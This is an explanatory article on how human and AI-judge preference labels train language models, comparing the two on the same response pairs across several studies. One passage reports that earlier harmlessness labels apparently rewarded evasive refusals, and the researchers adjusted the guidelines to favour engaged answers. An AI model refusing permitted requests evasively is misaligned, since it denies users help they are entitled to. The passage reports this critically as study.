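# Human and AI Preference Labels on the Same Response Pairs

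## What a preference label is and how models learn from it

A preference label records which of two responses to the same instruction a judge chose. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them to train a language model (a program that writes text by predicting it a piece at a time) to write more responses like the chosen ones. At first the labels came from people, but since 2022 developers have also prompted other language models to make the choice. How well AI labels can replace human labels depends on what a label contains and how training uses it.

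Suppose a user types, "Write a one-line reminder to my team that Friday's meeting has moved to 3 pm." One response reads, "Friday's meeting now starts at 3 pm." The other greets the team, gives the new time, asks everyone to update their calendars and report any clashes, and thanks them for their flexibility. The instruction and its two responses make up a response pair. A human annotator, a person asked to choose between the responses, might pick the first because the user wanted one line. An AI judge, a language model prompted to make the same choice, might pick the second because it is warmer and more complete. Each choice is a preference label, so the pair would be doubly labelled, with conflicting labels.

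Here x is the instruction, y1 and y2 are the responses, Z is the human label and Ẑ is the AI label. Z is 1 if the annotator chose y1 and 0 if the annotator chose y2. Ties also need a value. A common convention goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which contractors compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A verdict of "equally good" counted half for each clip, or Z = 0.5 in this notation, and the researchers dropped any pair that a contractor found impossible to compare. Ẑ can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible answer and a developer can store the probability of y1 as the label.

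### From choices to scores

A label covers one pair. Training needs a way to grade responses that nobody has compared, and the usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the chance of choosing y1 depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(y1 chosen over y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

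If the short reminder has a reward of 1.5 and the long one a reward of 0.5, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73. Annotators who fit the model would pick the short reminder about 73 times in 100. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates how often one beats the other.

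Adding ten to both rewards changes none of these percentages. Comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics involved. A score of 1.5 therefore means nothing on its own, and developers set the zero point by convention.

The model also simplifies how people choose. It predicts near-certainty when the gap is large, but people misread and misclick even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a contractor answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction at a gap of 5 from 99% to 94%. The model also assumes that everyone shares the same r. Liu and colleagues describe a common adjustment that multiplies the gap by a reliability figure for each annotator. At a gap of 1, someone with a reliability of 2 picks the better response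 88% of the time, and someone with a reliability of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Two labellers who rank every response identically will still disagree on some pairs if either is noisy, and so will two labellers who value different things. When a person and an AI judge disagree on a single pair, that pair therefore can't show whether noise or different values caused the disagreement.

### Training on the labels

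In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number r(x, y) for an instruction x and a response y. The loss for a pair, which training minimises, is −log σ(r(x, yw) − r(x, yl)), where yw is the chosen response, yl is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between the scores into a predicted probability that yw is preferred. Suppose the reward model currently scores the short reminder 1 point higher. If the label also favours the short reminder, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the label favours the long one, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap with a much stronger push. With a label of 0.6 for the short reminder, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 0.41, where the predicted probability is also 0.6. Training on that pair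 alone would settle there, whereas a label of exactly 1 would keep pushing the scores apart.

A reward model reproduces its labellers' choices only in part. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to each instruction, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. Their reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose labels were in the training data, and 69.6% of those made by contractors whose labels were held out. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

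The next step is reinforcement learning against the reward model. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses slightly more likely and low-scoring ones slightly less likely. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model π has moved from its starting point πref. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), this penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of response and keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, which limits over-optimization, the point past which higher scores come with worse responses. Under the best possible π, each response's probability is its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is its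 reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model wrote the two reminders equally often, a reward gap of 1 would make the short one 2.7 times as frequent as the long one with β = 1, and 7.4 times as frequent with β = 0.5. A reward model with the opposite gap, perhaps trained on an AI judge's labels, would favor the long reminder by the same factor.

Best-of-n selection uses the reward model without retraining anything. The developer draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the selected response beats a new one from the starting model. When the reward model is also the judge, the win rate is at most n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to score highest. That limit is 80% for four candidates and 94% for sixteen. The KL divergence from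 the starting model is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 for four candidates and 1.84 for sixteen. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression, which earlier work had taken as exact, is an upper limit. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) adds that the true value is very near the limit, because a language model has so many possible responses and each is so improbable. The method takes a lot of compute, since every user's request requires n responses, but it is useful in experiments. A reward model trained on human labels and one trained on AI labels can rank the same candidates, so differences in reinforcement learning don't affect the comparison. The win-rate formula doesn't show whether people would agree with the reward model's choice.

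Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the best possible π and solved it for the reward. Up to a term that is the same for both responses in a pair, the reward equals β log(π(y|x) / πref(y|x)), so the language model's own change in probability can serve as the score. The shared term cancels in the gap, and the loss for a pair becomes

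−log σ(β log[π(yw|x) / πref(yw|x)] − β log[π(yl|x) / πref(yl|x)]).

Before training, π and πref are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted probability for every pair is 50%. If training doubles the probability of the short reminder and halves that of the long one, the prediction rises to 80% with β = 1 but only to 53% with β = 0.1, which is why a small β lets the model move further from its starting point. Pairs that the model currently ranks against the label get the most weight, which is sensible when the label is right but gives extra weight to the mistake when it is wrong. On a summarization task with models of about 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, while PPO's did so 57% of the time. GPT-4 was the judge, so the evaluation relied on an AI's preferences even though people had supplied the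 training labels. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* that methods with an implicit reward, such as DPO, generally predict preferences less well than explicit reward models do.

### Where the two kinds of label came from

This arithmetic is the same whoever chose the preferred response, but for several years the chooser was always a person. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that a simulated robot could learn to do a backflip, a behaviour for which it is hard to write a reward by hand, from about an hour of contractors' comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text and released 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to general instructions, and their InstructGPT models made RLHF the standard method.

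*Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced AI labels. In it, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic trained an assistant without any human labels for harmfulness, though people still labelled 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. For harmlessness, the researchers took 182,831 instructions designed to draw out harmful answers, had a model write two responses to each, and asked a language model to choose between them in a multiple-choice question. The question included one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, such as a request to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities that the model assigned to options A and B became the label, which worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before answering, however, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the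 researchers got steadier behaviour by forcing them into the range from 0.4 to 0.6. By the arithmetic above, the target reward gap for such a label is at most about 0.41, however confident the judge was. The researchers then trained one reward model on both the human and AI labels. Training in which a model supplies some or all of the labels became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

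The two sources never labelled the same pairs, because people judged helpfulness on one set of instructions and the AI judge judged harmlessness on another. Bai and colleagues noted that they could have mixed the sources for both qualities, but they wanted to show that the technique worked without human labels for harm. Their crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But the human harmlessness labels behind that second assistant came from an earlier round in which workers picked the more harmless response, and Bai and colleagues suspected that this rule rewarded evasive refusals. By the time of the final ratings, they had told workers to prefer a response that engaged with the request over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The two assistants also began reinforcement learning from different starting models.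 Any of these differences, as well as the source of the labels, may have contributed to the better rating.

One test in *Constitutional AI* came closer to a direct comparison. The researchers wrote 438 pairs of responses and decided which response in each was better. They then measured how often their choices matched those of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and those of language models answering a multiple-choice question. The largest language models came close to the reward models when they reasoned step by step. The comparison was still indirect, because reward models stood in for human labelers and both kinds of model were scored against the researchers' own judgments.

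Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) observed in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that *Constitutional AI* had not compared human and AI labels. At Google, they took existing datasets of human comparisons and had a language model label the same pairs, which they estimated cost less than a tenth as much as human annotation. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, using the same instructions and responses for both.

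Because x, y1 and y2 are fixed, a difference between Z and Ẑ must come from the labellers or from how they were asked, not from one source having harder instructions or weaker responses to judge. How they were asked includes the wording of the question, the order of the responses, whether a tie was allowed, and whether the answer was a choice or a probability. In the invented example, the annotator who chose the short reminder may have read guidelines that put following the instruction first, while the AI judge was asked only which response was better. Given the same guidelines, the judge might have chosen the short reminder too. If it still chose the long one, the difference would more likely come from what the two labellers value or from noise, and separating those takes repeated labels on many pairs.

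## Putting the same response pairs to people and to a model

To compare human and AI labels, researchers keep everything except the labellers the same. They choose a set of instructions, have a language model write several responses to each one, and pair up the responses. They then write one set of criteria and ask an AI judge and several people to use it to choose the better response in each pair, usually allowing "equal" as an answer. Finally, they combine the people's answers for each pair into a gold label, which they treat as correct, and count how often the judge matches it.

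Two experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave the same response pairs to people and to a model. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, created new pairs to test whether scoring responses one at a time gives the same preferences as choosing between them. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, reused published pairs to study what happens when the two responses answer different instructions. Both used a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, as the AI judge, mainly because GPT-4 cost 20 to 50 times as much. GPT-3.5-Turbo is now several generations old, so its agreement with people is weak evidence about current judges, but the design problems are the same today.

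### Instructions and pairs

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues gathered about 5,200 instructions. Around 4,000 came from Dolly, a collection of requests written by people, 1,000 came from a set of 100 language tasks such as question writing, and 252 came from experts. Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, wrote five responses to each instruction, which made ten possible pairs. Each response was at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose between the responses in 46,500 pairs ("rankings") and separately scored 24,600 single responses from 1 to 7 ("ratings").

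When one model writes all the responses, the two in a pair tend to be close in quality. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo both scored about 80% of Alpaca's responses above 4 out of 7. Close pairs take people longer to judge. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate-level researchers compared answers to 50 questions. A comparison took 7.3 minutes on average when the answers came from six models of very different strength, and 10.4 minutes when Gemini 2.5 Flash had written them all. Close pairs are the more relevant test for RLHF, because during reinforcement learning a reward model has to tell apart responses from a single model. But people and the AI judge would probably agree more often on a dataset whose pairs differ more in quality, even if neither had become better at judging.

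Researchers can also filter pairs by the AI judge's own scores. Based on experiments with DPO, *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairs whose AI scores differ by 2 or 3 points on a 0–9 scale and, separately, pairs in which both responses score highly. Filtering by the gap in scores may be a good way to build a training set, but it would bias a comparison with human labels, because it would remove the pairs with the closest scores before any person saw them.

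The 2024 experiment reused existing response pairs. Bansal and colleagues took about 11,800 Reddit posts, each with two summaries, from data released by Stiennon and colleagues, and about 12,800 instructions, each with two responses, from Anthropic's helpfulness data. These pairs already had human labels, but the researchers collected new ones for 2,000 comparisons so that their workers and the judge could use the same criteria.

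### The question, and what "equal" means

The criteria in both years were that a response should be accurate, coherent (easy to understand and free of grammatical errors) and harmless. In 2023 Bansal and colleagues gave their guidelines and solved examples to both the AI judge and the human annotators before labeling began. The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

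The workers' form had three options: Response A, Response B, and "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", while the prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo allowed only a choice between the two responses. The researchers asked the judge about every pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, because an AI judge's choice can depend on which response comes first. If the judge picked a different response the second time, they recorded the pair as "equal".

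With this method, GPT-3.5-Turbo's label was "equal" for 47.1% of pairs, compared with 30.9% for the human workers. These figures can't show which found more ties, because "equal" meant something different for each. The researchers' conclusion that the judge hedged more is therefore doubtful. Workers chose "equal" when they compared two responses and found neither better, although the form discouraged that option. The judge didn't have that option, and its label was "equal" when its choice changed with the order of the responses. A judge that always picked the first response would be recorded as finding every pair equal.

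An AI judge can appear decisive or indecisive depending on how researchers let it express a tie. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families on pairs in which both responses followed every formatting instruction, the only thing the judges had to assess. One response in each pair was more assertive, wordier or more flattering. When the judges compared the two responses and could answer "tie", they did so for only 2% to 7% of pairs. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 7, 85% to 93% of pairs received identical scores.

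People also differ from one another in how often they choose a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, one annotator never used the tie option and another used it for 25.7% of pairs. Annotators who used it more agreed less with the group's consensus.

Ties also affect how much data is left for training. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues dropped every "equal" pair before training a reward model on the rankings, which left nearly half of the AI labels unused. Christiano and colleagues had instead credited each response in a tie with half a win. In the 2024 data, the order check turned 39% of the judge's choices between summaries of the same post and 27% of its choices between responses to the same helpfulness instruction into ties.

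### What the labels cost

In 2023 the AI judge's 46,500 rankings cost $600, or about 1.3 cents each, including the cost of showing it each pair in both orders. Its ratings cost $150, or 0.6 cents each. The researchers could afford human labels for only 500 randomly chosen pairs. Workers earned $18 an hour. Four ranked each pair and four rated each of the 1,000 responses, which made 6,000 labels for about $1,000, or 17 cents each. At that price, four human rankings for all 46,500 pairs would have cost about $31,000.

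A year later, only AI labels had become much cheaper. Bansal and colleagues paid $100 for about 50,000 AI comparisons (0.2 cents each) and $720 for 2,000 human comparisons (36 cents each). Two workers judged each human comparison, so a single human label cost about 18 cents.

Low prices for human labels also suggest that people had little time to work carefully. At $18 an hour, 36 cents pays for 72 seconds of work, split between two workers. The researchers in the study by Feng and colleagues spent 7 to 10 minutes on a comparison, which would cost $2 to $3 at the same wage. The gap suggests that a gold label from 2023 or 2024 often reflects less than a minute of each worker's attention. It doesn't prove that the crowdworkers rushed, because the answers the researchers compared were probably longer than Alpaca's responses or a summary of a Reddit post.

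### From several answers to one gold label

Bansal and colleagues had four human rankings for each of the 500 pairs, so they could test a person and the AI judge in the same way. They used the majority vote of the first three workers as the gold label, picking one of the three answers at random when all three disagreed. They then compared the fourth worker's answer and the judge's answer with the gold label.

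A label earned 1 point if it matched the majority label, half a point if exactly one of the two was "equal", and 0 if the labels were for opposite responses. The average over the 500 pairs was 62.7% for a fourth worker and 60.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The difference is 11 points out of 500, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did roughly as well as one more crowdworker.

Neither score is high. A labeller that answered "equal" to every pair would score about 65%, higher than both the worker and the judge, because about 31% of the majority labels were "equal" and it would get half credit on the other 69%. The half-credit rule also reduces the penalty for a source that produces many ties, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did because of the order check.

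How a study counts ties can change its agreement rate substantially. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared 96 pairs of conversations in which an assistant answered the same question. They marked 39 pairs as equally good, and on the other 57 their choice matched an AI judge's ranking 41 times. The paper reports 72% agreement, which leaves out the ties. Counting each tie as half a match would give 63%, and counting ties as disagreements would give 43%, assuming that the judge ranked one conversation higher in each tied pair.

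Scores from 1 to 7 need a different measure. For the 1,000 rated responses, Bansal and colleagues averaged three workers' scores, rounded the result, and measured its distance from the fourth worker's score and from GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The fourth worker was 1.08 points away on average and GPT-3.5-Turbo only 0.9. This doesn't necessarily make GPT-3.5-Turbo a better rater than a person, because a rater who avoids the ends of the scale will tend to score close to an average. GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly gave scores of 5 or 6 and gave a 7 less than 5% of the time, whereas people gave 7 to a large share of responses.

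The 2024 experiment gives agreement for each dataset separately:

| Response pairs | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, same post | 69% | 63% |
| Helpfulness, same instruction | 70.1% | 72% |
| Reddit summaries, different posts | 62% | 60% |
| Helpfulness, different instructions | 68.8% | 71% |

The two sources have similar averages, 67.5% and 66.5%, but the judge trailed people by six points on summaries of the same post and was slightly ahead on helpfulness. Part of the reason may be that its choices between summaries changed with their order more often. In their text, Bansal and colleagues also give 68% as the average agreement between people when the instructions differ, but their own results, 62% and 68.8%, average 65.4%.

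### Scoring one response or choosing between two

A labeller who gives one response a 6 and another a 4 has implicitly preferred the first, so in principle a developer could collect scores and work out the preferences later. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues checked whether this gives the same labels as asking for a choice. It usually didn't. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the two methods gave the same verdict on 42% of 42,000 pairs, and for people on 40.6% of 500 pairs. (The paper's introduction gives these results the other way round.)

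Most of the mismatches involved a tie under one method and a choice under the other:

| Labeller | Same verdict | A tie under one method only | Opposite choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 42.0% | 49.1% | 8.9% |
| People | 40.6% | 45.0% | 14.2% |

The researchers summarised this as ratings and rankings disagreeing on 60% of comparisons, which is accurate but easy to misread, because outright contradictions were much rarer. The share of matching verdicts also overstates agreement, because some matches happen by chance. If GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and choices had been unrelated, but each had kept its own share of ties, they would still have matched on about 38% of pairs, and people's would have matched on 33%.

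Part of the trouble is that a seven-point scale is coarse. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave so many responses a 5 or a 6 that 57.4% of pairs tied, and people's scores tied on 40.8%. People's scores also tended to be closer when their scores and choices favoured opposite responses, differing by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when both favoured the same response.

Workers also focus on different things when answering the two questions. One instruction called for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling" and named two people once each. Both responses failed to follow it. The first was a short question about which of the two people was better at peeling oranges. The second was a rambling story about an orange that ended by giving away the answer. The workers who scored the responses separately checked them against the instruction and gave the first 4, 4 and 5 and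 the second 2, 1 and 2. Two of the three workers who saw them side by side preferred the second, and one of those two found the first boring in comparison.

Seeing both responses was enough to change the scores. Bansal and colleagues ran a third version in which annotators scored two responses together, each from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by these scores differed from those implied by the separate scores on 58% of 500 comparisons. Using a stronger model as the judge reduced the disagreement between scores and choices only somewhat, from 58% of pairs with GPT-3.5-Turbo to 50% with GPT-4, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

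In the human half of this result, separate groups of 13 workers did the scoring and the choosing, so some of the inconsistency could come from differences in taste. In a workshop paper, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) removed that possibility by having the same people do both. They gave 33 graduate students in computer science 720 response pairs from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, with two students labelling each pair. The students scored each response from 1 to 5. At a different time, with the pairs in a new order, they either chose the better response and marked it as slightly or much better, or picked neither. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

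When the same student both scored the responses and chose between them, the two verdicts matched on 60% of pairs and were opposite on 12%. The students were more consistent than the crowdworkers in 2023, as one would expect when the same person answers both times. Two different students who both chose between the responses gave the same verdict 59% of the time and opposite verdicts 19% of the time. Changing the question therefore altered the verdict about as often as changing the student did, but reversed it less often.

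Dsouza and Kovatchev found that students agreed about as much when they scored responses as when they chose between them, although developers often assume that choosing is easier and so produces more agreement. The weighted kappa between students, a measure of agreement beyond chance in which 1 is perfect, was 0.40 for choices and 0.38 for preferences worked out from scores. The experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* did agree more when they chose. Some of them used the rating scale very differently, with average scores from 2.30 to 3.65, and choosing between two items removes that kind of difference. Whether choosing or scoring produces more agreement probably depends on the task and on how much training the annotators get in using the scale.

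The two students also disagreed about mostly different pairs under each question. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a pair ambiguous if the students' labels were at least 3 points apart, and the ambiguous pairs under one question overlapped with those under the other by only 25%. So a developer who discards "ambiguous" pairs removes pairs that were hard to judge under one question.

### Relabelling the pairs with models

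Dsouza and Kovatchev then labelled the same 720 pairs with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, in two ways. First, they inferred preferences from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. They treated the response with the lower perplexity as the preferred one and counted the 20% of pairs with the smallest differences as ties. Second, they prompted models for a score or a choice, as one would with an AI judge.

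Labels from perplexity agreed moderately well with the students' labels. Agreement improved as the models got larger but stayed below the agreement among the students. Prompting did worse. The smallest model's answers had no correlation with the human labels, and the other three models reached only 0.2 to 0.25. For most pairs of models, the perplexity labels agreed with each other, with a weighted kappa above 0.8, double the figure for two students. Even after training to follow instructions, a model agreed more with its earlier version than with people.

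These models were far weaker than the judges developers use today, so their low agreement with people is little evidence about current systems. The comparison is still useful as a warning about AI labels in general. Several AI judges may agree because they share a bias, and without human labels for the same pairs, their agreement would look like reliable data. Disagreement between models was also a poor predictor of which pairs people would find difficult, since the pairs on which the models disagreed overlapped by less than 7% with those on which the students disagreed.

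### The question used in training and the question used in testing

If scores and choices give different labels, a model trained on one may do badly when evaluators use the other. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B, and the evaluators compared those responses with ones from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

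When people chose between the responses, plain Alpaca won 33.9% of the comparisons. The reward model trained on scores raised this to 39.2%, and the one trained on choices raised it to 45.1%. When people scored the responses separately, the model trained on scores did slightly better, gaining 5 points over plain Alpaca compared with 4.3 for the model trained on choices. With people as evaluators, matching the training question to the test question had a clear advantage for choices and a negligible one for scores.

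The pattern was clearer in both directions when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the evaluator. In a second version with the smaller RoBERTa-Large as the reward model, training on scores won by 47.7% to 42.0% when the judge gave scores, and training on choices won by 47.3% to 43.9% when the judge made choices. The pattern remained when the researchers converted the scores into preferences and trained on them with the same loss as the choices, so the difference came from the labels and not the loss. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training labels, and a judge that answers a question consistently will naturally favour a model trained on its earlier answers to that question.

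Later work with a stronger judge supports using individual scores for training. In a study by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled the same responses in six ways, and the researchers built preference pairs from each set of labels and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on each set of pairs. Scoring one response at a time with a short prompt led to an average benchmark result of 43.45, compared with 41.47 for scoring two together and 34.03 for the model before training. Adding detailed guidelines and explanations to the paired version lowered its result to 40.33. Some of these benchmarks use an AI judge, so the results reflect AI judges' preferences at least as much as people's.

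AI judges are also less swayed by irrelevant changes when they score responses separately. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the response that an AI judge had rejected to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge switched to it in about 35% of cases when choosing between the two, and in 9% when scoring them separately.

### Responses to different instructions

Every comparison so far has been between two responses to the same instruction. In 2024, Bansal and colleagues also asked workers and GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare responses to two different instructions and pick the response that better answered its own instruction.

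One instruction asked why a dog without fleas kept scratching. The response that suggested dry skin and a bath had lost to one that recommended a vet. Another instruction asked for chili recipes, and a response that claimed to have no cooking experience had lost to one that asked what kind of chili the user wanted. The two losing responses look equally bad in the original labels. When an annotator compared them with each other, the response about the dog won because it at least answered the question.

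Comparing responses to different instructions puts their rewards on one scale. Ordinary preference labels can't do this because they determine only the difference between the rewards for two responses to the same instruction. Annotators could usually make these comparisons. When both responses had won their original comparisons, or both had lost, annotators still preferred one of them 71% of the time.

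The answers were less predictable, however. When a previous winner met a previous loser from a different instruction, annotators preferred the loser in 19% of comparisons and called the two equal in 28%. Some of these results are reasonable, since a response can beat a terrible alternative and still be mediocre. Others may reflect which instruction the annotator found easier or more pleasant to think about. The researchers warn that a response to "how to cook fried rice?" is hard to compare with a response to a request for help stealing a neighbour's wifi, because a good response helps in the first case and refuses in the second.

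Bansal and colleagues also trained models on these labels, using a version of DPO that they adapted to pairs with different instructions. On summaries, the resulting model beat the reference response 72.9% of the time, compared with 67.7% for ordinary DPO. On helpfulness data, the figures were 75.0% and 71.7%. GPT-3.5-Turbo again both supplied the labels and judged the responses. People agreed with each other seven percentage points less often on summaries of different posts than on summaries of the same post, so pairs that share an instruction are still better for testing whether a person and an AI judge have the same preferences.

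### Comparing the two sources with current judges

Better AI judges are less affected by the order of the responses, but the problem remains. Feng and colleagues showed the judge every pair in both orders and counted how often its verdicts disagreed. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of difficult pairs. People who took the same kind of test were inconsistent on up to a third of pairs in complex tasks. A researcher who shows each pair to the judge twice but to each person only once therefore measures only the AI's inconsistency. To treat people and the judge alike, the researcher could show people both orders, some days apart, and give both the same "equal" option in the same words.

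Repeated labels also show how much agreement is possible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. An AI judge can't be expected to match a person's slight preferences much more often than that person repeats them. The paper tests its models only on the strong preferences, which gives cleaner labels but makes agreement look higher than it would be on a full set of pairs.

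It has become harder to give people and AI judges the same criteria. Feng and colleagues found that judges contradicted themselves about 16% less often if they first wrote their own rubric for the question. A person labelling the same pair would not normally see that rubric, so the judge would use criteria the person didn't have. Researchers can show people the rubric, but then the AI has decided what they should look for. Giving both the same written guidelines, as the Bansal studies did, avoids this, but the judge is less consistent than when it writes its own rubric.

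A current AI judge may have been trained on the human labels it is being compared with, so its agreement with them could partly reflect memorization. Dsouza and Kovatchev considered it almost certain that the instruction-trained models in their study had encountered Anthropic's preference data during training, and the same concern applies to any newer judge and any well-known public dataset. New pairs with unpublished labels avoid this problem, but people have to label them, and AI judges have become cheaper much faster than careful human reading has.

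## How an AI judge's choice and a person's choice come about

A language model only continues text. To get a preference label from one, a developer writes a prompt whose natural continuation is a choice and converts that continuation into a label. A person reads the two responses and clicks an option. Either label can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the responses, such as which response came first or how the question was worded.

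### Reading a label from a model

Lee and colleagues' prompts for comparing summaries described the task, sometimes gave worked examples with answers, presented a Reddit post with two summaries, and ended with "Preferred Summary=". The researchers took the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one. If the model gave "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.20, the label for the first summary would be 0.60/0.80, or 0.75.

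*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) expresses a judge's preference as the difference between the log probabilities of the two options. In the example, that is ln 0.60 − ln 0.20 = 1.10. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1.10 gives a 75% chance of choosing the first response, so a reward model that fitted this label exactly would learn a gap of 1.10. This makes token probabilities convenient for training, but they may be inaccurate. A judge could give the first response a 75% chance on pairs where people split evenly, and only human labels would reveal the error.

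The alternative is to have the judge state its choice. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMAdBench* with eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put the same advertisement in four different places in a chatbot's answer and asked the judges to compare the versions two at a time. The judges answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more smoothly and which was better overall. They answered A, B or Tie and gave a reason of under 15 words. This method works even when a model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, but it hides how close a decision was, because a judge answers "A" whether its probability for A is 0.51 or 0.99.

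Giving AI judges a tie option doesn't reliably reveal which decisions were close. The prompt told the judges to choose Tie when uncertain, but when asked for their overall preference, none chose it for more than 4.4% of pairs, and GPT-5.4 chose it for less than 1%. The rate depended heavily on the question. When asked which version kept the rest of the answer more useful, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Tie for 70% of pairs if the advertisement carried a "Sponsored" label and for 91% if it didn't.

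A developer can also ask the model to reason before it chooses. Lee and colleagues first asked the model to explain which summary was better in up to 512 tokens. They then pasted the explanation into the original prompt and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. The label then depends on the explanation, including any mistakes in it. In one case the model called a summary inaccurate for describing the author's girlfriend as a college graduate, though the summary had mentioned her "lack of college graduation". The model chose the other summary.

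### When the order changes the choice

An AI judge has to read one response before the other, and its choice often depends on which comes first. Suppose a judge compares the short and long reminders about Friday's meeting twice, with the order reversed the second time. These invented results show how the method of combining the two answers affects the label:

| Probability of choosing the short reminder when it comes first | Probability when it comes second | Average | Label if a reversal counts as a tie |
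|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Short |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Equal |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 | Equal |

Lee and colleagues averaged the two probabilities, whereas Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie when the judge's choice changed with the order of the responses. With probabilities of 0.70 and 0.40, the methods nearly agree, because the average of 0.55 gives a target reward gap of 0.20 and a tie gives a gap of 0. With 0.95 and 0.45, averaging gives a gap of 0.85, while a tie still gives 0. The tie rule then discards what seems to be a real preference for the short reminder as well as a bias towards the first position, since the judge was almost certain about the reminder when it came first and nearly undecided when it came second.

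Calling a tie when the judge's choice changes with the order of the answers makes more sense for deciding which of two systems is better, where a false win may do more harm than a missed one. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 as a judge and counts a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. For training data, averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders discards less information, provided the developer keeps the resulting probability. Rounding 0.55 to 1 would turn a slight preference into a full-strength label.

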